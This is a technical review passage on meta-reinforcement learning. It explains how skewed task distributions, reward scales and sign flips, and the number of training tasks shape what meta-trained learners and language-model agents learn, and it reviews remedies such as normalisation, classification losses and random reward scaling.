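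Chen and colleagues train the policy with REINFORCE on its own choices. With many samples and small steps, the parameters follow the gradient of the expected reward, and the biases change at the rate

$$\dot b_1 = -\dot b_2 = 0.2\,\big[\rho\,\sigma'(m_1) - (1-\rho)\,\sigma'(m_2)\big]$$

The slope σ′(*m*) equals σ(*m*)(1 − σ(*m*)). It is largest, at one quarter, when the policy gives both actions equal probability, and approaches zero as the probability of either action approaches one, whether or not that action is correct. The first term in the brackets is the first context's pull towards action 1, and the second is the second context's opposite pull.

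If training starts with every parameter at zero and ρ is 1/2, the two pulls cancel, so the biases stay at zero. The two weights grow together, so both *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> rise and the policy comes to depend entirely on the context.

With ρ = 0.8 the pulls no longer cancel, and *b*<sub>1</sub> immediately grows at 0.03 per unit of training time. One unit is 50 updates at the step size Chen and colleagues use. In the equations, *m*<sub>1</sub> initially grows at 0.076 per unit, compared with 0.001 under balanced training, while *m*<sub>2</sub> falls at 0.074 per unit, so the policy gets worse in the second context.

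The biases outpace the weights because the two contexts look so similar. Raising both weights by 1 adds only 0.2 to each margin, while raising *b*<sub>1</sub> by 1 and lowering *b*<sub>2</sub> by 1 adds 2 to the log-odds of action 1 in both contexts. If one context is more common, favouring its action in both contexts increases reward fastest. Even a small imbalance starts this process, since *m*<sub>2</sub> initially falls for any ρ above 0.504.

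### Why the collapse lasts

Once the policy almost always chooses action 1, σ′(*m*<sub>2</sub>) is close to zero, and training in the second context barely changes the policy. This is because the policy learns only from actions it tries, and it almost never tries action 2. According to the equations, after 800,000 updates at ρ = 0.8, the probability of the correct action in the second context is below 0.1%, compared with about 98% under balanced training.

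Chen and colleagues show that both *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> eventually grow without limit, so the policy recovers from this collapse and chooses correctly in both contexts. For ρ = 0.8, however, the equations put the recovery beyond 10¹² units of training time. Since 800,000 updates cover only 16,000 units, the collapse is permanent in practice.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) had studied a similar trap in *Ray Interference*. Their problem also has two contexts, two actions and a bias that the contexts share, but the contexts are equally common and have no input in common. They measured how much learning in one context undoes learning in the other by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is −1 when the gradients are exactly opposed. The cosine was −0.5 everywhere in their problem, but it is −0.98 in the model of Chen and colleagues because its contexts share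 nearly everything.

When the contexts are equally common, the trap can be a plateau, in which the policy masters one context, gets worse at the other, and then learns the second very slowly. A long plateau is more likely when the policy's initial performance is more uneven, so a balanced mixture doesn't guarantee that training will avoid one. The clean result at ρ = 1/2 also depends on starting with every parameter at zero, where the policy performs equally well in both contexts.

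Schaul and colleagues found that the problem disappeared if they removed the shared bias, trained on actions chosen uniformly at random, or supplied the correct action to the policy. When a policy learns from its own trials, the learning signal is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of the correct action, so it vanishes when the policy is badly wrong. Supplying the correct action makes the signal proportional to 1 − π, which is largest when the policy is badly wrong. Learners trained by imitating good actions may therefore be less prone to this collapse than learners trained on reward, although they can still copy a skew in the actions they imitate.

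### The permanent offset

Even after the recovery, some preference remains. The biases settle at

$$b_1 = -b_2 \;\rightarrow\; 0.2\,\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.8 the fraction is 4, so *b*<sub>1</sub> approaches 0.277 and *b*<sub>2</sub> approaches −0.277. If the policy is then given a new context, (0.5, 0.5), where both actions give the same reward, the biases contribute 0.4 log 4 to the log-odds of action 1. The weight *w*<sub>1</sub> also ends up larger than *w*<sub>2</sub> by 0.2 log 4, and the weights add half of this difference to the log-odds. The total is 0.5 log 4 = 0.693, so the policy chooses action 1 two-thirds of the time.

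The permanent offset is less dangerous than the collapse that precedes it. It does no harm when the two rewards are equal, and limited harm otherwise, because the weights keep growing while the biases stay put, so any fixed difference between the rewards eventually outweighs the offset. The offset is also of some use for diagnosis, since a tie reveals a preference that performance on ordinary tasks would hide.

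### Weight decay and the size of the skew

The weights of real networks cannot grow for ever. Chen and colleagues model this limit by subtracting a weight decay penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters, from the reward. With λ = 0.0001, the parameters settle at finite values.

The policy trained at ρ = 1/2 then scores 0.5693 on every test mixture, because it performs equally well in both contexts. This score includes the penalty; the reward alone is about 0.586, which means the policy chooses correctly 93% of the time.

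Chen and colleagues trained 11 policies, at values of ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and evaluated each on all 11 mixtures. Training at 0.4 or 0.6 did little harm, and those policies scored almost the same everywhere. Policies trained at 0.3 or below, or at 0.7 or above, acquired large action biases, and their scores depended heavily on the test mixture. Solving the equations for four training mixtures gives these penalised scores:

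| Training share of the first context (ρ) | Score on the training mixture | Score with the shares reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| 0.6 | 0.570 | 0.568 |
| 0.7 | 0.539 | 0.460 |
| 0.8 | 0.559 | 0.440 |

The policies trained at 0.7 and 0.8 do worse than the balanced policy even on their own training mixtures. Chen and colleagues attribute the large biases to premature convergence to poor local optima. At these mixtures, the equations have another solution that follows the context and scores higher, but training from zero does not reach it. Lange and Sprekeler similarly found that the reward landscape for memory-based learners can have several local maxima, each with a different strategy.

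Chen and colleagues write that learning to use the context "relies critically on a balanced distribution of training tasks". In their results, however, a 60–40 split barely harms this learning, and the harm increases abruptly when the larger share is somewhere between 60% and 70%.

All these results assume infinitely many samples per update. To check them, Chen and colleagues ran ordinary REINFORCE with 128 sampled episodes per update for 800,000 updates, with and without weight decay. The parameters fluctuated around the predicted curves. At ρ = 1/2 the biases stayed near zero, and at ρ = 0.8 they grew large enough to override the second context for the whole run. The plots show one representative run per setting, which is enough to confirm the equations but not to measure variation between runs.

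### Permuting the actions in FrozenLake-Obscure

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues train a language model on tasks designed so that no action is usually the best choice. In the game FrozenLake, a player crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The standard actions are up, down, left and right. In their version, FrozenLake-Obscure, the actions have neutral labels, and each new environment assigns the four directions to them at random. Even if most maps require moving down, no label means "down" more often than the others.

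The model plays four different maps in a row in the same environment, so the meaning of the labels stays the same. After each map, it writes a short hint that it receives with the next map. A good hint lists what each label does. Success on the first map depends partly on luck. If there are holes on three sides of the starting square, a player who doesn't know the labels has a three in four chance of falling into one on the first move.

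The starting model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Training raised its success rate from about 18% to 45% on the first map and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gain from the first map to the fourth grew from 10 percentage points to 31. Chen and colleagues saw similar improvements on larger maps and in sequences of eight.

These figures are good evidence that the model learned to work out the labels and pass the information on, but weaker evidence about action preferences. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the model chose each label and did not train a comparison model with fixed labels. The instructions also tell the model not to assume anything about the mapping. The link to the two-context analysis is therefore a reasonable inference, but the experiment does not isolate it.

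Permuting the labels was not sufficient alone either. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues credited every attempt with the total reward from all the maps, but this did not train the model effectively on FrozenLake-Obscure. Their final method credits each attempt, and each hint, with the average reward from that point on. A hint that records the right mapping then gets credit for the later maps it helps to solve, and earlier failures don't reduce that credit.

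The trained model also improved in two games it had not practised, a crafting game with hidden recipes and a simulated computer terminal. In the terminal game, it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, so this gain probably did not come from carrying information between tasks. Chen and colleagues then applied the method to a 27-billion-parameter model in three science and engineering domains, such as inferring a physical system's equation from samples. The model closely matched the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max, so the training method likely works beyond toy games, but these domains did not test action preferences.

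### From two actions to large networks

The two-context model proves that a skew in which action is best is enough to create a preference, even without hidden information or a shortage of data. In the model, the preference arises because parameters that act in every context learn faster than those that tell contexts apart. Large networks have such parameters too, and when they learn from their own choices, they also get little information about actions they rarely try.

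The threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 is specific to this pair of contexts, penalty and starting point. Contexts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be much easier to tell apart and would interfere less. A large network can create that kind of separation in its hidden layers. Schaul and colleagues suggest that deep networks may allow different units to specialise, and note that some systems trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus. They also warn that interference can take other forms in large networks, such as competition over what to remember.

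The model also leaves out the inner loop. Its policy reads the reward of each action directly, whereas a learned learner has to discover the rewards by trying actions. An early preference could therefore do more damage in a learned learner, because a learner that never tries the second arm never receives the information that would correct the preference.

Language models prefer some actions to others before any meta-training begins, and one source of these preferences is the actions' names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models a slot machine with three arms and varied only the arms' names. They measured regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. Qwen3-32B's regret was 0.00 when the best arm was called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", and 0.79 when those two names were swapped. With random strings as names,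 it was 0.16, about the same as UCB's.

Other models differed widely. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo-3.1-32B reached a regret of 1.00 with swapped names, even though the rewards had no noise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly stayed close to UCB, but its regret reached 0.56 when the names were misleading descriptions of clothes. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Such preferences come from associations in text, so balancing how often each arm wins in meta-training addresses them only if the names also vary. The neutral labels in FrozenLake-Obscure avoid most of this problem.

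Position or habit can have a similar effect. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models from 2025 choose 100 times between planets X and Y, which each gave a reward 25% of the time. The models almost always chose X first. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet at least four-fifths of the time in between 90% and 97% of runs. The favoured planet was sometimes Y. In one setting, DeepSeek's choices split evenly between the planets across its runs, so the first choice alone does not explain the pattern. The models also tended to stay with whichever planet had given a reward early. In the unequal version of the game, X was always the better planet, so the experiment did not test whether the models would abandon X when Y was better.

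*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a related tendency for models to repeat the action that appears most often in their context, even if its reward is low. A weak initial preference could contribute to this tendency, because each choice adds another copy of the action to the context. The two-context model has no memory, so it cannot show this effect.

Finally, an agent can ignore its observations even if no single action was usually best during training. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents whose written reasoning stayed varied but stopped depending on the problem. They trace this to problems where all of the agent's attempts earn about the same reward. The reward then gives training almost no direction, while regularisation, the extra terms that keep the model varied and close to its starting point, still affects training in the same way on every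 problem. Training only on the problems whose rewards varied most made the reasoning depend more on the problem and improved performance. Balancing how often each action is best would not remove this cause, because attempts can earn equal rewards even in a balanced set of tasks.

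## How reward magnitudes and reward meanings are absorbed

A task distribution can have skewed rewards even if every action is best equally often. Tasks with much larger rewards than others can dominate training. If good outcomes always give about the same reward, the learner can come to rely on that amount to recognise a good outcome. If one kind of object is always rewarded, the learner can head for it without checking its reward. These biases enter through different parts of the system, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

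### Large returns dominate training

Suppose a task distribution contains two equally common families of games, with a maximum reward of 100 per game in the first and 1 in the second. The outer loop maximises average total reward, and a gain of 2% of the maximum in the first family raises that average twice as much as going from zero to a perfect score in the second.

This imbalance works like a skew in how often each task occurs. Let *J<sub>e</sub>* be the learner's reward in environment *e* as a share of the maximum, and *c<sub>e</sub>* the maximum itself. The objective is then

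$$\max_\theta\ \sum_e p(e)\,c_e\,J_e(\theta)$$

Multiplying *c<sub>e</sub>* by 100 has the same effect as drawing that environment 100 times as often, so the high-reward family gets 99% of the weight. In the two-context model of Chen and colleagues, the contexts could be equally common but the first could give four times the reward. If the policy still observed the same numbers, training would follow the same path as at ρ = 0.8 and collapse in the same way.

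An ideal learner that could tell the families apart immediately and had the capacity for both would do its best in each regardless of *c<sub>e</sub>*. The imbalance matters when tasks must share the network's limited capacity and gradient steps, or when the learner must choose its first actions before it knows which family it faces.

Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, studied this problem in a transformer that learns from its history of observations, actions and rewards and never receives a label for the current task. The transformer feeds two outputs. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates *Q*, the return to expect after an action. The standard losses are

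$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \big(Q(h_t,a_t)-y_t\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -Q(h_t,a),\quad a\sim\pi(h_t)$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the transformer's representation of the history, and the target *y<sub>t</sub>* is the latest reward plus the discounted estimate of future return. Both losses depend on the size of the returns. If the critic is wrong by 10%, its loss is 100 when the true value is 100, but 0.01 when the true value is 1.

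Giving every task the same maximum return does not fully equalise the tasks' influence on training. The robot tasks in ML45, the set of 45 training tasks from Meta-World, have similar optimal returns, but some are harder to learn. The estimated values therefore diverge between tasks early in training, and the tasks that the learner masters first gain influence.

### How AMAGO-2 changed the losses

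Grigsby and colleagues turned the critic's job into classification. The critic gives probabilities to a fixed row of bins, each standing for a value. A target between two bins is split between them, with more weight on the nearer one. For bins at 2 and 3, a target of 2.25 gives the lower bin a weight of 0.75 and the upper bin 0.25. (The formulas in the paper's appendix have the two weights swapped.) The loss is

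$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = -\sum_i \text{twohot}(y_t)_i\,\log p_i(h_t,a_t)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the critic gives to bin *i*. The size of this loss depends on the probabilities and the number of bins rather than directly on the size of the return.

The new actor loss imitates selected actions from past experience:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\mathbb{1}\big\{Q(h_t,a_t) > \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(h_t,a')]\big\}\,\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

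The first factor is 1 if the critic rates the past action above the policy's average, and 0 otherwise. An action better by 0.01 therefore counts as much as one better by 100.

The clearest evidence that return scale causes the problem comes from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Grigsby and colleagues trained learners on five of the games, then trained new ones with the rewards in Coinrun, the easiest game, multiplied by 100 and those in Climber divided by 10. With the standard losses, the new learners recovered most of the earlier performance in Coinrun but failed to improve in the other four games. With the classification losses, rescaling did far less harm, although learning took more gradient steps. Each condition had only two training runs, but the games were otherwise unchanged, so the size of the rewards must have caused the difference.

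The results on other benchmarks mostly fit this explanation:

- **ML45:** After 100 million steps, the new losses gave more than double the success rate of Meta-World's original RL² result at the same point, and 1.4 times its rate at 400 million steps. Changing the critic mattered most. These are scores on the training tasks, so they show better training rather than better generalisation.
- **Atari:** One network learned ten games whose scores differ by orders of magnitude. The new losses did much better in eight. The standard losses won in the two games where even random play produces unusually large returns.
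- **POPGym:** In 27 memory tasks with returns between −1 and 1, the two kinds of loss performed about equally well, as the explanation predicts.
- **BabyAI:** The new losses did better across 68 grid-world tasks, of which 18 were held out for testing. Few of the tasks benefited from a second attempt, so this is weak evidence about learning within a lifetime.

The comparison was also fair to the standard losses, because their critic already had a layer that normalised values across all tasks together. Grigsby and colleagues attribute only part of the difficulty of training on many tasks to uneven returns.

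Later work supports the diagnosis. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) describes differences in reward size as "an implicit task prioritization". It finds that reward normalisation only partly corrects the imbalance, while a classification loss balances the gradients across tasks. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) uses classification for rewards and values in humanoid control, without normalising rewards.

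McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that researchers had been comparing results across two versions of Meta-World's rewards. In the older version, the reward in one task rises to about 1,200 per step. The newer version keeps rewards between 0 and 10 in every task. All the multi-task methods they tested did better with the newer rewards. On a set of ten tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 74% for PaCo and from 61% to 83% for MOORE. The two versions also differ in how they reward partial progress, so scale may not explain the whole gain.

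### The size of a reward as a cue

A black-box learner receives rewards as inputs, so it can also absorb their usual size. Suppose every training machine has ten arms, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others always give 0.1, and the learner gets 100 pulls. One good strategy is to try the arms in turn and stay with the first that gives more than 0.5.

Another strategy is to compare rewards by trying arms until two different payouts have appeared, then staying with the better arm. This takes one extra pull when the first arm is the best. The table gives the average total for each strategy on the training machines and on two machines with different payouts.

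| Best arm pays | Other arms pay | Stay above 0.5 | Compare rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.1 | 95.95 | 95.86 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,900 | 9,586 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 5.7 | 28.8 |

On the machine that pays 100 or 10, the learner with the fixed threshold stays with whichever arm it tries first, usually one that pays 10. On the machine that pays 0.3 or 0.03, it never settles on an arm. The objective favours the fixed threshold because it earns more in training, but the difference is less than 0.1%, so training could produce either strategy.

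Black-box learners can use exact reward sizes, as the network trained on eleven-armed machines did. If every payout doubled, the payout that had indicated arm 2 would indicate arm 4.

Reward size can also encourage task identification by revealing which training task the learner is in. *Vintix* (2025), which trains a transformer to predict actions in many tasks, scales the rewards by a different factor for each task. It reports that this scaling, together with normalised observations, significantly improved performance because tasks became harder to identify from raw values and the model had to rely more on context.

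*Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warned that rewards with different statistics at test time could interfere with a learner's inference about its task, especially for RL², which, unlike MAML, takes in the reward at every step. McLean and colleagues' results fit this concern. RL² did much worse with Meta-World's older, larger rewards than with the newer ones, while MAML did about equally well with both. They think this is probably because RL² received the raw rewards as input, which made training harder. However, each learner was trained and tested on the same version, so the experiment did not test the effect of changing rewards after training.

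### Tests with changed rewards

Few experiments rescale, shift or reverse a meta-trained learner's rewards at test time. The closest evidence on scale comes from *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which describes OmniRL, a learner trained only on randomly generated tasks. The paper reports that OmniRL needed "proper reward shaping" (changing an environment's rewards to make learning easier) to work on familiar benchmark environments.

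In CliffWalking, where the learner crosses a grid beside a cliff, the usual reward is −1 per step and −100 for a fall. OmniRL instead received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling and −0.03 for any other step. In Pendulum, where it had to swing up a pendulum, the original reward *r* became

$$r' = \max\left(\frac{r}{30}+0.1,\ -0.1\right)$$

This compresses the rewards into a range from −0.1 to 0.1. Every original reward below −6 becomes −0.1, so the learner cannot distinguish a bad position from a terrible one.

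OmniRL's network receives the reward as a plain number, so it could plausibly depend on the reward's usual size. But Wang, Shao and colleagues give no scores without reward shaping, and some of their changes do more than rescale the reward. In Switch, a two-agent game, they added a reward of 0.08 for moving closer to the goal and a penalty of 0.12 for moving away, which gives the learner information that the original reward lacks. Their report therefore shows that the form of the reward mattered, but not how much of the problem came from its size.

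In *Uncertainty-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robust Radar Tracking* (2022), doubling the rewards during training gave the best results in two unknown test environments, and much larger or smaller scaling factors gave worse ones. The reward in that system competes with a loss term that encourages generalisation, so the result reflects the balance between the two terms. It does not show how a trained learner responds to unfamiliar rewards.

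*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies attacks that corrupt rewards at test time. Because an in-context learner adapts to the rewards it receives, an attacker can steer its behaviour without changing its weights. The paper proposes training that makes learners robust to these attacks. This robustness could conflict with adapting to new rewards, since a surprising reward may come from an attacker or from an environment whose rewards differ.

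The most thorough test of altered rewards used language models that had not been meta-trained for the purpose. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a model its earlier attempts at a task along with their rewards. They reversed the rewards, replaced them with random values or removed them. The tasks came from two coding benchmarks and a text-based science environment. In every condition, the model did better than a baseline with no memory. Even with reversed rewards, its results were closer to those with true rewards than to the baseline.

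In a second experiment, six models each received a fixed set of five earlier attempts at coding problems. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over the baseline. In another 133, the true rewards helped no more than random or reversed ones. The true rewards gave the best result in only 14. This count may understate the effect of rewards, because the 133 include ties between true and false rewards.

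Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to imitation. Showing a model its earlier programs raised the share of new programs that matched one of them from 16% to 34%, even without rewards. True rewards made the model slightly more likely to repeat its best program and less likely to repeat its worst. The effect of a reward was about 14% as large as the effect of showing the program at all.

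Unlike the learner with the fixed threshold, these models barely use the reward, so changing its scale or sign can have little effect on their performance. Stable performance under changed rewards is therefore good evidence of adaptation only if the learner needs the rewards to succeed.

### Hearts and traps

A learner can also memorise what an object is worth. Kirsch and colleagues built a small grid world with one heart and one trap. Collecting the heart gave a reward of 1, collecting the trap gave −1, and nothing else gave a reward. The learner and both objects started each episode in random positions. The learner saw an image with separate layers for its own position, the heart's position and the trap's position.

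After meta-training in this world, the recurrent network collected hearts from the start of its lifetime. Kirsch and colleagues then swapped the rewards, so that hearts gave −1 and traps gave 1. The network kept collecting hearts and received negative rewards. Their symmetric learner, SymLA, started with near-zero reward in both versions and learned from experience which object to collect.

The swap multiplies every reward by −1, so this is one of the few direct sign-flip tests of a meta-trained learner. Hearts gave positive reward in every training lifetime, so a world with harmful hearts had a prior probability of zero. The result therefore does not show that black-box learners generally fail sign-flip tests.

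This failure differs from the fixed threshold because the network could recognise the heart from the image alone, so it did not need the reward to choose where to go. If the network has stopped using the reward, rescaling the reward cannot change its behaviour.

### Normalising rewards and returns

Remedies for these biases can change the loss that trains the network or the rewards it receives as input. Changing the loss can stop large returns from dominating training, but stopping the learner from relying on absolute reward size requires changing the input rewards.

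The simplest remedy is to normalise each task's rewards:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here μ is the mean reward in the task, σ its standard deviation and ε a small number that prevents division by zero. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* applies this formula at every step, with running estimates for each task. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies it to two bonus rewards in language-model training, so that they contribute comparably whatever their original size. Lin and colleagues use the average normalised total reward across their games as the outer loop's objective.

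Normalising rewards in both the loss and the input addresses both dominance by large returns and reliance on reward size. In the constructed example, the first payout becomes zero whether it was 10 or 0.03, because there is nothing yet to compare it with, so the learner has to try another arm. If the second arm pays more, its first payout becomes 1 on any of the three machines.

Normalisation discards the absolute value of a reward, which is sometimes useful. Normalising with running estimates also makes a constant reward shrink over time. After one poor reward and *n* equal good ones, the latest good reward has a normalised value of 1/√*n*, or 0.2 after 25. Subtracting the mean can also change the goal. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches an exit, each normalised reward is zero, and the learner no longer has an incentive to leave quickly. Dividing by the standard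 deviation without subtracting the mean avoids this last problem, but only if the rewards vary.

PopArt normalises the critic's targets instead. In its multi-task form, each task *k* has its own critic output *q<sub>k</sub>*, with a running mean and scale for that task's returns:

$$Q_k = \sigma_k q_k + \mu_k, \qquad \mathcal{L}_k = \left(q_k-\frac{y-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

When the mean and scale change to μ′ and σ′, PopArt adjusts the output layer's weights *w* and offset *b* so that its predictions in the original units stay the same:

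$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}$$

PopArt removes differences in scale from the critic's loss but keeps them in the critic's predictions. Its multi-task form requires each piece of experience to be labelled with its task, so Grigsby and colleagues could not use it. PopArt addresses dominance by large returns, but the fixed threshold can remain if the policy still receives raw rewards.

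### Compressing and classifying returns

A sign-log transform, or symlog, needs no task labels:

$$\text{symlog}(y)=\text{sign}(y)\,\ln(|y|+1)$$

Symlog turns 1 into 0.69 and 100 into 4.6, so a hundredfold difference becomes less than sevenfold. This reduces the dominance of large returns but doesn't remove it. Symlog has an exact inverse, but it gives differences between large returns less weight. It also does little for very small returns, since it leaves 0.01 almost unchanged. Applied to the input, it would bring very large rewards closer to the familiar range but keep their order, so a learner could still use a fixed threshold, at symlog(0.5) instead of 0.5.

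AMAGO-2 combines symlog with its classification loss, whose bins cover returns from −100,000 to 100,000, with finer spacing near zero. The critic averages over the bins and then reverses the transform, which creates a bias when outcomes are random. Suppose an action returns 0 or 100 with equal probability. Its average return is 50, but the average of the transformed values is 2.3, which converts back to about 9. The critic would therefore rate a guaranteed return of 10 above this action.

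*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that classification with the ordinary categorical loss also discards a target's exact position within its bin. Splitting the target between two bins, as AMAGO-2 does, preserves that position. However, AMAGO-2's actor loss ignores how much better one action is than another, and it somewhat reduces exploration because it trains the policy to imitate only actions from past experience.

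These losses help keep large returns from dominating training, but the learner can still use reward size as a cue because AMAGO-2 gives the transformer the previous reward as an input.

### Scaling rewards at random

Random scaling acts on the cue directly. For each training lifetime, the training program draws a positive factor *c* and gives the learner

$$\tilde r_t = c\,r_t$$

If *c* varies over several orders of magnitude, a threshold of 0.5 no longer identifies a good arm, and the learner has to compare payouts, which discards any useful information in their absolute size. In the constructed example, the comparison strategy earns 0.09 less per lifetime on the original machines. The remedy also depends on the range of *c*, since a factor far outside that range is still unfamiliar to the learner.

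The outer loop should not use the scaled rewards in its objective. Otherwise, a lifetime with *c* = 100 would count 100 times as much as one with *c* = 1, and large returns would dominate the objective again. The objective can use the original rewards if the tasks have similar scales, or normalised returns if they do not.

A positive factor does not change which objects are good, so none of these remedies would have taught the recurrent network to avoid hearts after the swap. The training tasks would also have to vary which objects are good. In the heart-and-trap world, making *c* negative in half of the lifetimes would be enough, provided the objective also used the reversed rewards. The network would then have to find out in each lifetime whether hearts or traps gave positive reward.

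## How the number of training tasks changes what is learned

Changing the rewards or action labels between lifetimes makes a network learn them afresh only if it cannot memorise the variants. A network trained on 100 shuffled copies of a game can store 100 solutions and look up the right one. With enough copies, networks usually start to learn afresh in each lifetime instead, although the number of copies needed varies widely between experiments.

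### Memorising, identifying and learning

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) studies this change in image classification, where the learner receives correct labels instead of rewards. Each task was made from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random projection and reassigning the ten labels at random. A transformer received 100 images one after another and predicted each label before receiving the correct one. Its weights stayed fixed within a sequence, as in any black-box learner.

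They trained separate networks on between one and about 17 million tasks. For each network, they subtracted its accuracy on the first image of a sequence from its accuracy on the last. They did this for the training tasks, for new tasks made from MNIST, and for tasks made from other datasets, such as Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing.

Networks trained on few tasks classified images from those tasks correctly from the start, so they did not improve within a sequence. They had memorised the tasks and could apparently recognise each one from a single scrambled image. Networks trained on more tasks improved within a sequence, but only on training tasks. This is task identification, in which the network uses the early examples to select a stored solution. Networks trained on still more tasks also improved on new tasks and on datasets absent from training, so they had acquired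 a general way of learning.

A network can improve on a training task through either task identification or general learning. Testing it on a new task can distinguish the two, because a network that only recognises training tasks has nothing to recognise there. A network that does not improve may have memorised the task, or it may have learned nothing and still be guessing, so its accuracy matters too.

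Kirsch and colleagues needed at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network to get general learning. They did 32 training runs at each of several task counts around the transition from memorising to generalising. Almost every run clearly did one or the other, and at around 6,000 tasks identical set-ups could do either. In another experiment, networks memorised when trained on 16,384 tasks but generalised with 65,536. The threshold therefore depends on the network and the data, and a single run near it is weak evidence of what a task set produces.

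A general learner in this sense can learn many kinds of task, but not necessarily well. After 99 labelled examples, the transformer trained on MNIST tasks classified 74% of images correctly in new MNIST tasks, 62% in Fashion MNIST and 19% in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Guessing would give 10%. A classifier trained by gradient descent on the same examples reached 70%, 51% and 15%. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, reached only 25% on MNIST. Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of a network's memory predicted its learning ability better than its number of weights did, so extra tasks may do little for a learner with too little memory.

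### A threshold in linear regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler problem in which they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. Each example has an input *x* and an output *y*, which is *w* · *x* plus noise. A transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts each output from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew *M* tasks at random and trained the transformer only on examples from those tasks.

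They compared it with two exact methods. The first takes the *M* training tasks as its prior and estimates *w* as

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of training task *i* given the examples so far. This is ideal task identification, because the estimate is always a mixture of training tasks. The other method, ridge regression, uses the whole distribution that the tasks came from as its prior, so it can estimate a *w* that never occurred in training.

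With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched ideal task identification, performing optimally on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. With 32,768 training tasks, it matched ridge regression on new tasks, even though ideal task identification with the same 32,768 tasks still did much worse there.

This result limits the Bayesian account of meta-training. An ideal learner would use its training tasks as the prior, which minimises the training loss. The transformer trained on 32,768 tasks departed from this ideal and had a slightly higher training loss, but it solved new tasks better. So a network that optimises its objective imperfectly can inherit less from its training tasks than a perfect optimiser would.

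Raventós and colleagues also varied the amount of data per task. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression and made them worse on new tasks, but with 32,768 or more tasks, it moved them towards ridge regression. Collecting more data without adding tasks can therefore make a learner more dependent on its training tasks.

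The threshold rose to about 32,000 tasks when *w* had 16 numbers and about 65,000 when it had 32. It grew roughly in proportion to the length of *w*, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A smaller transformer needed only 2,000 to 4,000 tasks. Weight decay also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse overall.

### Whether generalisation lasts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a competition between two predictors. One has the training tasks as its prior and the other has the distribution behind them. The first fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. Networks tend to find simple solutions first, so the general predictor can win early in training and lose later. The log-odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

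$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

*N* is the amount of training and *D* the number of tasks. Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and the last term is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. The first term grows less than proportionally with training, and memorisation takes over once that term exceeds the penalty.

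Adding tasks raises the complexity penalty. It can also shrink the advantage in loss, because a dense enough set of training tasks is nearly as good a prior as the full distribution. Both effects delay memorisation. In experiments on predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns, the delay grew superlinearly with the number of tasks. The formula also predicted the networks' outputs very closely in linear regression and a classification problem.

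Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very large task sets. Raventós and colleagues found that, above the threshold, further training only brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. In Wurgaft and colleagues' urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorisation. These findings may differ less than they seem to, because the formula allows the delay before memorisation to become infinite when the two predictors give almost the same answers. In practice, a designer with a fixed training budget only needs the delay to be longer than that budget.

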